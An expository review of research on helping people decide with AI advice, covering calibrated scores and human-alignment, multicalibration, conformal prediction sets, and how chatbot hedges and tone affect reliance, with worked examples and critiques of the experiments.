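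Both confidence figures in their work refer to one particular outcome, such as a patient having pneumonia, so an AI that is 80% confident that a patient does not have pneumonia has a score of 20%.

### A calibrated score that misleads

Suppose a doctor's confidence that a patient has pneumonia is either low or high, and the AI's score is either 40% or 60%. The four combinations are equally common.

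| Doctor's confidence | AI's score | Actual chance of pneumonia | Best answer | Chance that the best answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 10% | No | 90% |
| Low | 60% | 80% | Yes | 80% |
| High | 40% | 70% | Yes | 70% |
| High | 60% | 40% | No | 60% |

The AI is perfectly calibrated. Of the patients with a score of 40%, 40% have pneumonia (the average of 10% and 70%), and of those with a score of 60%, 60% have it (the average of 80% and 40%). The doctor's confidence is informative too, since pneumonia is more common when her confidence is high (55%) than when it is low (45%). But when her confidence is high, patients with the higher AI score are less likely to have pneumonia (40%) than those with the lower score (70%).

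This could happen if old scars on the lung look like pneumonia to both the doctor and the AI. When both are confident that it is pneumonia, a scar is often the reason. When only the doctor is confident, she has usually found something the AI has no data on, such as a bad cough. When only the AI is confident, the scan usually has a faint shadow that she missed.

The best answers in the table are right 75% of the time. To give them, the doctor has to say no when she and the AI are both confident, and yes when only one of them is. If she never treats a higher score as evidence against pneumonia, her best option is to say yes unless both figures are low, which makes her right 70% of the time. That is five percentage points below the best answers, but still better than following only the AI's score (60%) or only her own confidence (55%).

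Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call people rational if higher confidence never makes them less willing to act. By this definition, a doctor who treats a patient when she and the AI are both 70% confident should also treat an otherwise identical patient when both are 80% confident. The definition is narrow, because a doctor who knew the table would be foolish to stick to that rule. In practice, she would have to learn from experience that a higher score is sometimes a bad sign, and many people in Li and Steyvers's dot experiment failed to learn this kind of pattern.

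The proof shows that infinitely many situations have this problem. In some of them, the AI reports exactly the right chance given everything it can observe, so a better model of the same data would not help. The result also applies to another person's advice if it is given as a confidence figure. But the proof doesn't show how common these situations are, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez describe the cases they constructed as very stylised.

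### Human-alignment

The doctor would have no such trouble if the chance of pneumonia never fell when her confidence rose, the AI's score rose, or both did. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call this property human-alignment:

P(outcome | h, b) ≤ P(outcome | h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′

Here h and h′ are levels of the person's confidence, and b and b′ are AI scores. The maximum alignment error is the largest fall that breaks this rule. In the pneumonia example, the chance falls from 70% to 40% when the doctor is confident and the AI's score rises, a violation of 0.3. It falls from 80% to 40% when the AI's score stays at 60% and the doctor's confidence rises, so the maximum alignment error is 0.4.

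Their main theorem limits how much a rational person needs to lose. If no violation is larger than α, even after setting aside a fraction of up to α/2 of the cases at each level of the person's confidence, then some rational rule falls short of the best possible rule by at most

α × [u(1,1) − u(0,1) + 1.5 × (u(0,0) − u(1,0))]

The first number in each bracket is the decision (1 to act, 0 not to), the second is the outcome (1 if it occurs, 0 if it doesn't), and u is the value of that combination. If a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the limit is 2.5α. The limit is zero when alignment is perfect, so a rational rule can then be the best possible. With an alignment error of 0.02, a rational person need not lose more than five percentage points of accuracy.

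The theorem is much less useful for larger errors. In the pneumonia example, its limit on the loss is 2.5 × 0.4 = 1, or 100 percentage points, while the actual loss is five percentage points. A later paper by the same researchers describes the loss as proportional to the maximum alignment error, but only the limit on the loss is proportional to that error.

Misalignment also does no harm unless it changes which decision is best. If missing a case of pneumonia is five times as bad as treating a healthy patient, the doctor should treat whenever the chance of pneumonia is above one in six. She should then treat everyone except patients for whom both her confidence and the AI's score are low. This rule is rational, so she loses nothing, even though the scores and the alignment error are the same as before.

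Alignment depends on the order of the AI's scores, not their size. Standard recalibration and deliberate inflation both keep that order, so neither can improve alignment. Misalignment therefore doesn't explain why inflated scores did better than the originals in Vodrahalli and colleagues' experiment, even though Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez cite that result as part of what they wanted to explain.

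### Correcting the score for each level of confidence

Correcting the AI's score separately for each level of the person's confidence can improve alignment. In the pneumonia example, the doctor would first say whether her confidence was low or high. If it was low, the system would show 10% instead of 40% and 80% instead of 60%. If it was high, it would show 70% instead of 40% and 40% instead of 60%. She could then say yes whenever the score was above 50%, and be right 75% of the time.

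This is a form of multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018 as a standard of fairness. It requires a score to be calibrated within each of many groups as well as overall. Here, the cases are grouped by how confident the person was. If a score of 70% means a 70% chance in every group, a higher score always means a higher chance, so the score is aligned. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove an approximate version, in which calibration to within α/2 in every group keeps the alignment error at or below α.

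To make the correction, a designer can take past cases in which the person had low confidence, sort them by the AI's original score and divide them into, say, five equal groups. If the outcome occurred in 12% of the cases in the lowest group, the system shows 12% for any new case that falls in that group. The designer repeats this for every other level of confidence. With a fixed number of groups, halving the permitted error takes about four times as many past cases, and even more are needed when some levels of confidence are rare.

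People could easily misuse a corrected score, because it already takes their own confidence into account. Suppose the doctor is confident and sees a corrected score of 40%. If she thinks her own opinion should raise the chance above half, she will say yes, and her overall accuracy will be 70%, the same as without the correction. She has counted her own evidence twice, an error that Amin and colleagues call correlation neglect. Her rule is still rational in the narrow sense that she never treats a higher score as a worse sign. The theorem shows that the best rule is among the rational ones, but not that people will choose it.

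### Looking for misalignment in existing data

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for misalignment in an earlier dataset from Vodrahalli and colleagues. They used 15,063 predictions by 471 Americans on the four tasks about paintings, sarcasm, cities and incomes. People's confidence in an outcome rose more when the AI gave that outcome a higher score, whatever their initial confidence. This supports the assumption that people treat higher scores as stronger evidence.

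Alignment was best in the cities task, with one violation, and worst in the incomes task, with a maximum error of 0.298. The cities task was also the only one in which people's final confidence separated the two outcomes better than the AI's score did. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez take this as support for their theory.

The other tasks fit the theory less well. Alignment was worst for incomes, yet people's AUROC was 79.9%, almost the same as the AI's 80.0%. For paintings, people scored 82.0% and the AI scored 86.7%, although the maximum alignment error was only 0.058. The AI also outperformed unaided people by 14 points for paintings but by less than three for incomes, and this difference could easily matter more than alignment.

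The violations are uncertain too. Each task had only about 32 cases, and the researchers divided the AI's scores into eight ranges, so each range had about four cases. One unusual case could make a higher range look worse than a lower one, no matter how many people judged it. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez urge caution about their conclusions because they compared different tasks and didn't vary the alignment within a single task.

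### A card game with adjustable alignment

In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) made that change in an online game. Of the 703 people they recruited, 401 played in one of four groups and 302 supplied data for correcting the AI's scores.

In each of 24 rounds, the computer picked one card at random from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Players saw 21 cards from the pile, rated their confidence that the picked card was red and guessed its colour. They then saw the AI's confidence score for red and could revise both answers. Players gained a point for a correct final guess and lost a point for a wrong one, and each point was worth £0.12.

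The design made the AI calibrated by pairing each of its 12 scores with two piles, one with more red cards than the score implied and one with equally fewer. For example, a score of 46% might appear once with a pile that was 55% red and once with a pile that was 37% red.

To vary alignment, the researchers changed which 21 cards people saw. One group saw a fair sample. A second group saw a sample that the computer had biased towards the AI's score. If the pile had more red cards than the score implied, each black card was four times as likely as each red card to be chosen next. At any given score, these players therefore tended to see fewer red cards when the pile contained more of them, so they were often more confident in red when red was less likely. A third group saw cards with the opposite bias, which exaggerated the difference between the pile and the score. The fourth group saw cards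 biased towards the AI's score, but with scores corrected by multicalibration.

| Cards shown | AI's scores | Maximum alignment error | Average alignment error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair sample | Original | 0.06 | 0.0003 |
| Biased away from the AI's score | Original | 0.10 | 0.0007 |
| Biased towards the AI's score | Original | 0.20 | 0.0069 |
| Biased towards the AI's score | Corrected | 0.12 | 0.0024 |

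The average error is the mean size of the violations, counting zero wherever the chance did not fall.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez counted a guess as right if it matched the more common colour in the pile, so luck in which card was drawn didn't affect the result. When a player's first guess was wrong, the two better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to end with the right colour than the group whose cards were biased towards the AI's original score. The statistical evidence for this difference was very strong.

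It's less clear that alignment caused the 15-point difference, because the manipulation also changed which cards people saw. For example, one pile was 55% red but had an AI score of 46%. People whose sample was biased towards the score would see mostly black cards and guess black. The AI's score also favours black, so nothing on the screen would suggest that they were wrong. With the opposite bias, people would see mostly red cards and guess correctly. The least aligned group disagreed with the AI less often, so the AI probably had fewer chances to correct a wrong guess. Shared errors between people and the AI could therefore explain much of the difference.

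Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez made separate comparisons for rounds in which the first guess was wrong and rounds in which it was right. This controls for biased cards misleading people more often, but not for whether the AI was wrong in the same rounds. They calculated the best accuracy any rational rule could achieve in each group, and it barely differed, so the limit in their theorem can't explain a 15-point gap.

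The group with corrected scores provides a fairer test because it differed from the least aligned group only in the AI's scores, with the same kinds of piles and biased cards. The correction reduced the maximum alignment error by 40% and the average error by about two-thirds. But it made people only about two percentage points more likely to end with the right colour, whether their first guess had been right or wrong. The evidence for an improvement was very strong when the first guess was right, but the odds that the improvement was real were only about 2.6 to 1 when it was wrong.

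The researchers suggest that finer groups or more data would make the correction more effective. But the best rational rule was about equally accurate in every group, so better alignment may not have been able to improve accuracy much. The score also already included players' own confidence, so some players may have given that confidence too much weight, and 24 rounds gave them little time to learn not to.

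### Learning the best rule

Alignment might help more when people have longer to learn. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies this with a mathematical model of someone who makes a series of decisions and sees the outcome after each one. It measures regret, the total value the learner loses compared with someone who knew the best rule from the start.

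Without alignment, knowing the best guess for one combination of self-confidence and AI score doesn't help with any other. The card game had 12 AI scores, and the researchers sorted players' confidence into four levels, which makes 48 combinations to learn separately. With perfect alignment, players have the much easier task of learning four cut-offs, one for each level of confidence. For example, they might guess red above an AI score of 70% when their own confidence is very low, and above 30% when it is very high.

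Let H be the number of levels of self-confidence, B the number of AI scores and T the number of decisions. Without alignment, every learning method faces some situation in which its regret grows at least in proportion to

√(H × B × T)

With perfect alignment, Corvelo Benz and colleagues give a simple method whose regret grows no faster than

√(H × T × log T)

The number of AI scores no longer appears in this method's regret limit, so an AI could report its confidence to the nearest percentage point, instead of as "low" or "high", without making the limit worse. When there are few levels of self-confidence compared with the number of decisions, H drops out as well. The formulas describe how regret grows but leave out constant factors, so a hospital can't use them to calculate how many cases its doctors would need.

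Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested the idea with computer programs on data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. Three programs used the assumption that a higher AI score is never a worse sign, and a fourth learned each combination of AI score and human confidence separately. The first three had lower regret than the fourth in all four card groups and in every earlier task except the one on incomes. They did well even in the least aligned card group because they need only part of human-alignment. The chance of the outcome has to rise with the AI's score at each level of the person's confidence, but it doesn't have to rise with the person's confidence.

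The income data did not meet even this weaker condition. The maximum alignment error was 0.673, more than twice the 0.298 that Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reported from the same dataset in 2023. The later analysis used ten ranges of AI scores instead of eight and four levels of self-confidence instead of three, so the measured error seems to depend heavily on how researchers group the cases.

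These results show that alignment makes a good rule easier for a program to find. People may not think to use a different cut-off for each level of their own confidence, and may not remember enough past cases to set the cut-offs well. The model also assumes that the learner sees every outcome, but a bank doesn't see whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan, and a judge doesn't see what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The researchers leave that harder problem for future work.

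### Asking for the person's confidence first

Multicalibration requires measuring the person's confidence before showing them a score, because people's confidence tends to move towards the AI's. The person therefore has to judge every case alone first, which takes time and, as the experiments on answering first found, can either help or hurt. In *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Steyvers and Kumar (2023) list the timing of AI assistance among the design choices whose effects researchers still need to understand.

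The answers also have to be reliable. Suppose the doctor in the pneumonia example reports the wrong level of confidence one time in five and follows the corrected score. She will be right 65% of the time, less than the 70% she could get by combining the uncorrected score with the confidence she actually feels. If her reports were completely random, every level would need the same correction, so asking her would not help.

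Collecting enough past cases may also be difficult. In the card game, the correction used four levels of confidence with five groups in each, so it required estimating 20 corrected scores. After exclusions, the researchers had 24 rounds from each of 260 people, which is 6,240 rounds in total, or about 300 per score. A doctor who judged 20 patients a day would need more than a working year to supply that many cases, and someone would have to find out the true diagnosis for each one. Pooling data from many doctors would be faster, but doctors may differ in what they mean by "high" or "low" confidence.

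A corrected score might also confuse its users. The doctor in the example would see 80% if she reported low confidence and 40% if she reported high confidence in the same X-ray reading. Unless someone explained why, she could reasonably conclude that the AI was unreliable, or change her report to get the score she preferred.

Checking alignment is easier than correcting it. Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest collecting confidence ratings and outcomes from the people who will use an AI, then measuring how well different models align with them. People would need to state their confidence only during this trial. A hospital could then consider alignment alongside accuracy when choosing a model. The hospital would have to group cases the same way for every model, or differences in grouping could look like differences in alignment.

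## Does it help to show a set of possible answers instead of one?

A confidence score shows how sure an AI is of one answer, but not what else the answer could be. If a model gives a patient a 45% chance of pneumonia, the doctor may also want to know whether the likely alternative is bronchitis or any of ten other diseases. A prediction set is a list of possible answers built to include the right one a chosen percentage of the time, such as 80%. It is like a prediction interval, but it lists categories instead of giving a range of numbers. Designers often build these sets with conformal prediction, which works with any model that gives each possible answer a probability.

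### How conformal prediction builds the list

The designer starts with held-out cases, which have known answers and were not used to train the model. Each case gets a score of one minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. The score is near 0 when that probability is high and near 1 when it is low.

The designer then sorts the scores from lowest to highest and picks one as a cut-off. In the standard version, which *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) sets out, the cut-off is the kth score, where

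k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

Here n is the number of held-out cases and 1 − α is the target rate. For a new case, the system subtracts each possible answer's probability from one and lists every answer for which the result is no higher than the cut-off.

Suppose the target is 80% and there are nine held-out cases, with scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. Then k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.70, so the system will list any answer with a probability of at least 0.30. If the model's probabilities for a new patient are 0.45 for pneumonia, 0.35 for bronchitis and 0.20 for asthma, the doctor sees pneumonia and bronchitis.

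If the new patient comes from the same source as the nine held-out cases, the score of the right diagnosis is equally likely to fall in any of ten positions among their sorted scores, from below all nine to above them all. In eight of those positions it is no higher than the eighth score, which is the cut-off, so the list of diagnoses contains the right one 80% of the time. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or overconfident, but a poor model gives many right answers a low probability, which raises the cut-off and makes the lists longer.

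A higher target also makes the lists longer. At 90%, the cut-off is the ninth score, 0.90, and the doctor sees all three diseases. At 95%, k rounds up to 10, but there are only nine scores, so the system has to list every possible answer for every patient.

### What the guarantee covers

Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, give the guarantee as

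1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the right answer) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The upper limit assumes that no two scores are equal. Both limits require the held-out and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A hospital would violate this requirement if it set the cut-off with images from one scanner and then applied it to images from another.

The probability in the formula is an average over possible samples of held-out cases, so an unlucky sample can produce a cut-off that is too low. With nine held-out cases and a target of 80%, the lists have about a one in five chance of containing the right answer for fewer than 70% of new patients. With 999 held-out cases, the rate will usually be within 2.5 percentage points of the target.

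The guarantee is also an average over new cases, so it may not hold for a particular kind of patient. Among 100 patients, the set might contain the right diagnosis for 57 of 60 typical patients and 23 of 40 unusual ones. That is 80% overall, but only 58% for the unusual patients. It is easy to apply the average to one patient by mistake. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) makes this mistake in an example where a set lists two diseases, concluding that the patient has one of them with 95% probability.

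### What the length of the list conveys

A longer list usually means that the AI is less sure, but length is only a rough guide. In the example, a patient with a 92% chance of pneumonia would get a list of one disease. A patient with probabilities of 50%, 28% and 22% would also get a list of one, even though the model estimates a 50% chance that this diagnosis is wrong.

A list also leaves out how likely each answer is, which a doctor needs to know to weigh the consequences of a decision. "Pneumonia or bronchitis" could mean that pneumonia is twice as likely as bronchitis or half as likely. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that, for this reason, the best way to use a prediction set is not fully defined, whereas someone with calibrated probabilities can work out the best decision. Lists are most useful when there are many possible answers, because when there are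 only two, a list can only name one or both.

### Making people choose from the list

If people may choose an answer that isn't on the list, they still have to judge when to trust the AI. Straitouri, Wang and colleagues propose to remove that judgement by making people choose from the list. The person can then never be right when the list omits the right answer, but has fewer wrong answers to consider when it doesn't. The accuracy of the two arrangements is

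restricted choice: c × r

free choice: c × f + (1 − c) × g

Here c is the share of lists that contain the right answer. When the list contains it, people find it at a rate of r if they must choose from the list and f if they may also choose an answer outside it. When the list doesn't contain it, people who may choose outside the list find it at a rate of g. Suppose c is 95% and g is 40%. Requiring people to choose from the list then produces more right answers if r is more than about 2.1 percentage points higher than f. If c is only 80%, r has to be more than ten points higher.

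The designer also has to choose the target rate. Lists that are too short often omit the right answer, while lists that are too long give little help. Straitouri and colleagues therefore look for the target that makes people most accurate, rather than using a conventional figure such as 95%. Their results come from simulations. On photographs in ten categories, people working alone were right about 94.7% of the time and three AI models 92.8% to 96.4% of the time. Simulated people who had to choose from the lists were right about 99% of the time.

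The simulation assumed that when the list omits an answer, people choose among the others in the same proportions as before. For example, if people shown a cat say "cat" 70% of the time, "dog" 20% and "deer" 10%, removing "deer" raises "cat" to 70/90, or 78%. Real people may not keep to these proportions. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) extends the method to several experts, but again tests it by simulation.

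*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tested restricting people to the AI's list of possible answers. A total of 2,751 online participants sorted 1,200 distorted photographs into 16 categories, giving 194,407 answers. On their own, people were right 76.0% of the time and the AI was right 84.8% of the time. Some participants could choose only from the list, while others could also click "Other" to pick any category. When the list was empty, both groups could choose freely.

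People who had to choose from the list were more accurate than people with free choice at every target rate that gave competitive results. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain this by noting that, among people with free choice, there were more cases in which the list contained the right answer and they got it wrong than cases in which the list omitted it and they found it. But some of these errors must have been wrong choices from the list, which restricting people to the list would not prevent. The direct comparison between the groups is better evidence that the restriction helps.

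The study also offers a way to find the best target without simulating people. There are only as many cut-offs to try as there are held-out cases, which was 120 here. The method starts with the middle one. It assumes that a person who picks the right answer from a list would also have picked it from any shorter list that contained it, and that a person who misses it would also have missed it on any longer list. One response can therefore replace tests of about half the remaining cut-offs. On all but the easier photographs, people were more accurate with shorter lists that contained the right answer. This fits the assumption but can't prove that it holds for each person.

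*Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) defends restricting people to the list, arguing that free choice works well only if they understand when to choose from it. Online workers looking at blurry photographs may have little basis for judging this. But a doctor who has spoken to the patient may know something the AI does not, so g could be much higher and restriction could do harm. Straitouri, Wang and colleagues accept that experts should be able to switch the system off in extreme circumstances.

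Restricting people to a set of options has since worked in a task with a series of decisions. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game about containing wildfires. People who chose from a list of actions narrowed down by an AI scored about 30% better than people who played alone, and over 2% better than the AI. Most of the 30% could come from the AI, which was much better at the game than unaided people, but the 2% suggests that people's choices added something to the AI's.

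### Lists of varying length

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it helps to vary the length of the list with the AI's uncertainty. Each of the 450 participants did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, naming the emotion in an online comment, or saying what kind of thing a name in a sentence refers to. In each task, one group had no help, one always saw the AI's three most likely answers, and one saw a conformal set. The researchers set the target for the conformal sets so that both kinds of list would contain the right answer about equally often. Participants could choose an answer that wasn't on the list, and they learned the right answer after each choice.

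The last two columns show how far people with conformal sets outperformed the other groups, in standard deviations of individual accuracy.

| Task | Possible answers | Average length of conformal set | AI's first answer right | Gain over no help | Gain over three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 20 | 1.68 | 83.3% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 10 | 2.49 | 67.2% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 20 | 1.82 | 91.1% | 1.0 | 0.7 |

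All six gains were statistically significant. On the emotions task, people were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with three answers. When Cresswell and colleagues gave a new group slightly longer sets on this task, accuracy was 56.9%, although a difference that small could be chance.

The benefit was largest when the set contained a single answer. That answer is normally the AI's first answer, so an ordinary recommendation might have helped as much in those cases. The experiment had no group that saw only the AI's first answer, with or without a confidence score. On the emotions and names tasks, the AI's first answer was right more often than any group of people. The lists didn't show which answer the AI ranked first, so people couldn't simply copy it, and this may have made them less accurate.

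People chose an answer from the conformal set about as often as the sets contained the right one. On the objects task, for example, they chose from the set 95% of the time, after reading on screen that they should expect 94% of sets to contain the right answer. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that varying the size of the sets helps people see when they can trust one. But the overall rate doesn't show that people rejected the sets that lacked the right answer. If 6 sets in 100 lack it and people reject 5 of the 100 at random, on average 4.7 of the rejected sets will contain the right answer.

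### Long lists and unfamiliar images

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) used a much harder task, with 1,000 possible labels. Each of 600 participants labelled 16 images with no AI, the AI's first answer, its first ten answers, or a conformal set with a target of 95%. The single answer and the ten answers came with confidence scores. The conformal set was ordered by confidence but had no scores. Everyone could search for other labels.

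Four of each person's images were normal, and the researchers had distorted the other 12 with effects such as heavy blur, snow or frost. The AI had not been calibrated on distorted images, so the guarantee did not apply to them. The researchers also sorted the images into easy and hard by how much probability the AI gave to the right label.

On easy distorted images, all three displays always contained the right label, but people did worst with the conformal sets. They were right 79.5% of the time, compared with 85.7% when shown ten answers and 89.6% when shown one. On hard normal images, accuracy was 74.2% when the sets averaged 8 labels and 52.8% when they averaged about 52.

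Conformal sets did best against the other AI displays on hard distorted images:

| Display | Smaller sets: display contained the right label | Smaller sets: people were right | Larger sets: display contained the right label | Larger sets: people were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 23.6% | – | 52.2% |
| One answer | 0% | 16.9% | 10% | 40.9% |
| Ten answers | 60% | 36.3% | 20% | 30.1% |
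| Conformal set | 90% | 45.1% | 90% | 51.1% |

The smaller sets averaged 30 labels and nearly doubled people's accuracy compared with no AI. The larger ones averaged 91 labels, and people did no better with them than alone, even though the sets almost always included the right label. The other displays made people less accurate on those images. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may be better to show no predictions in such cases. A system could do this by hiding any set above a certain size, but the experiment didn't test this.

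Each half of the table is based on only ten images. The conformal sets also contained the right label unusually often for images this distorted. In other samples of distorted images, the researchers typically found a rate of about 80%, and even that isn't guaranteed for other kinds of unfamiliar image. If a set leaves out the right label, people who are required to choose from the set can't correct the mistake.

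Over all 16 images, people were right 41% of the time without the AI, 63% with one answer, 64% with ten and 66% with a conformal set. The small lead for conformal sets depends on the mix of images, since three-quarters were distorted. In a job where most images are normal and easy, people might do better with a single answer.

### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments compared the sets with different displays. Cresswell and colleagues compared them with unordered lists of three answers without scores, and found that varying the number of answers helped. Zhang and colleagues compared them with displays that included scores, and found that the sets were no better on easy images. Both results could be true if a set is more useful than a plain list of fixed length but less useful than one good answer with a confidence score.

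The lists also differed greatly in length, and 50 object labels take much longer to compare than two emotions. In the labelling experiment, when people with conformal sets mislabelled a normal image, the right label was on their list 60% of the time. Long lists can be a problem in medicine too. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared conformal sets with the labels that several experts had given to the same cells. The sets reliably included the right class, but often added unlikely ones.

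A longer set of possible answers doesn't necessarily mean a case is harder for a person. In Cresswell and colleagues' experiment, unaided people did worse on the cases where the AI's sets were longer. But on the hard distorted images, unaided people did much better where the sets were longer (52.2% compared with 23.6%), so a long set there was a reason for people to rely on their own judgment.

Sets can also improve decisions about some groups of people less than others. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024), participants classified examples that involved people from different groups, and prediction sets usually made them more accurate. The improvement was smaller for older people and people of unknown age, on whom the AI was less accurate. Making the sets contain the right answer equally often for every group widened the gap, and participants became less accurate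 on some groups than they had been without help. To reach the same rate for a group on which the AI is less accurate, the system has to show longer sets, which people find harder to use.

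## How should a chatbot show that it may be wrong?

A chatbot can express doubt in ordinary sentences, for example by opening an answer with "I'm not sure, but". Researchers call this verbalised uncertainty. *U-Lens* (2026) lists several forms, including hedges, statements of confidence, explanations of what is uncertain, and notes about which parts of a text may be unreliable.

A single confidence score works less well for a chatbot's answer than for a classifier's verdict, because the answer usually contains many claims. Suppose an answer about a medicine makes ten claims, each 95% likely to be right, and the errors are unrelated. On average, 9.5 of the claims will be right, but the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The chatbot could accurately show either 95% or 60%, but the reader couldn't use either figure to decide whether to check the dose or the side effects.

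Readers also judge how certain an answer is by how it is written. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answer, even when the extra length did not improve its accuracy. Fluent, detailed prose around a hedge can therefore weaken the hedge's effect.

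### How to word a hedge

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions. Most of them could see answers from a fictional search engine that used a language model. Some saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but", and others saw impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but". First-person hedges made people agree with the system less often and made their final answers more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggests that accuracy rose because people accepted fewer of the system's wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

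Users may take "It's not clear" to mean that doctors don't know either, whereas "I'm not sure" can only be about the speaker. But finding a significant effect for only one of the two hedges doesn't prove that their effects differ. Kim and colleagues recommend testing the wording with users before releasing a system widely.

The strength of the wording matters too. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer, depending on the words that introduced it:

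| Opening words | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| I'm not completely sure, maybe it's | 0% |
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| I'm not entirely sure, maybe it's | 8% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I'm fairly sure it's | 68% |
| I'm sure it's | 88% |
| I am certain it's | 96% |

When the chatbot hedged, people mostly stopped relying on its answers. "Not sure" and "not entirely sure" had nearly the same effect, so a chatbot could not use them to distinguish a 30% chance of being right from a 60% chance. All the figures are multiples of four, which suggests that each may rest on as few as 25 judgements. The three weakest phrases each contain two hedges, "not sure" and "maybe", so either hedge alone might put people off less.

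In the same paper, the hedge that chat models produced most often was "I'm not sure", with 2,338 occurrences, more than three times as many as "I'm not entirely sure". This hedge leads people to disregard the answer almost completely, which is appropriate only if most of the answers that follow it are wrong.

A chatbot could instead match its wording to its confidence. Steyvers and colleagues asked people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right. When people read the model's ordinary explanations, their estimates were less well calibrated than the model's own confidence and distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well. A second experiment varied how certain the explanations sounded. When the researchers looked only at results where the wording matched the model's confidence, people came closer to the model on both measures for all three language models, although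 they were generally still less well calibrated.

The researchers applied this rule to responses they had already collected, so they did not test a chatbot that matched its wording to its confidence. They also measured people's estimates, not whether people made better decisions. Even wording that perfectly matches the model's confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones any better than that confidence does.

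### Plain answers and confident ones

A chatbot can express too much uncertainty or too little. In *Confronting verbalized uncertainty* (Xu, Song and Lee, 2025), 156 people played the word-guessing game Codenames with help from a language model. They trusted the model more, were more satisfied and played better when it expressed medium uncertainty than when it expressed high or low uncertainty. This was true whether or not the model's advice was accurate.

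The medium level did best in both cases, so it can't have worked by warning people about bad advice in particular. If a designer always used the medium level, every answer would have the same tone, which would be as unhelpful as an AI that always reports 70% confidence.

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, tested tone and detail together. Their 304 participants each judged 12 factual claims and 12 opinions, rating each one before and after reading an AI response. They used a slider from 0% (certainly false, or complete disagreement) to 100% (certainly true, or complete agreement). The responses were hedged, plain, or assertive (using words such as "undoubtedly"). Half were short, and half contained more facts, statistics and citations.

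Plain responses moved people furthest towards the AI's view, by an average of 15.6 points, compared with 13.2 for assertive responses and 10.6 for hedged ones. Plain responses also made people more likely to change sides than hedged ones did, while assertive responses had no such significant effect. After a hedged response, people moved away from the AI's view 22.7% of the time, compared with about 17.5% for the other two tones.

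On the factual claims, the AI was always right, and people's accuracy rose from 63.3% to 80.0% after they read its responses. A hedge therefore did harm whenever it made someone less willing to accept one of these answers, and the experiment couldn't show whether hedges protect people from wrong factual answers. Wu and colleagues also excluded ten people who got fewer than half of the factual claims right, and these probably included some of those least willing to follow the AI.

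Adding detail to a short, hedged response also moved people about 3.7 points further towards the AI's view, while removing the hedge moved them 5.8 points. But adding detail multiplied the odds that people would change sides by about 2.4, and removing the hedge by about 2.1. A detailed response with a hedge therefore made people change sides about as often as a short one without a hedge. If the same is true of wrong answers, a hedge at the start of a long answer full of statistics may do little to stop people from being misled.

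### Marking the doubtful parts

A chatbot can mark the parts of an answer it is unsure about instead of hedging the whole answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three ways to do this. In the study, 192 people read answers that GPT-4o mini had written in advance to eight difficult medical questions, then answered each question themselves with yes or no. Four of the model's eight answers were wrong. People could follow the links in an answer or search the web before deciding.

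One group saw a bar showing the model's stated uncertainty about the whole answer. A second saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty figure. A third saw words shaded red according to how low a probability the model had given them. The fourth saw no uncertainty information.

| Display | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Final accuracy | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
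|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Bar for the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Diagram of claims | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Shaded words raised overall agreement with the AI, by about six points both when it was right and when it was wrong, so they didn't help people tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The bar and the diagram made people less confident in their own answers without significantly changing how often they agreed with the AI.

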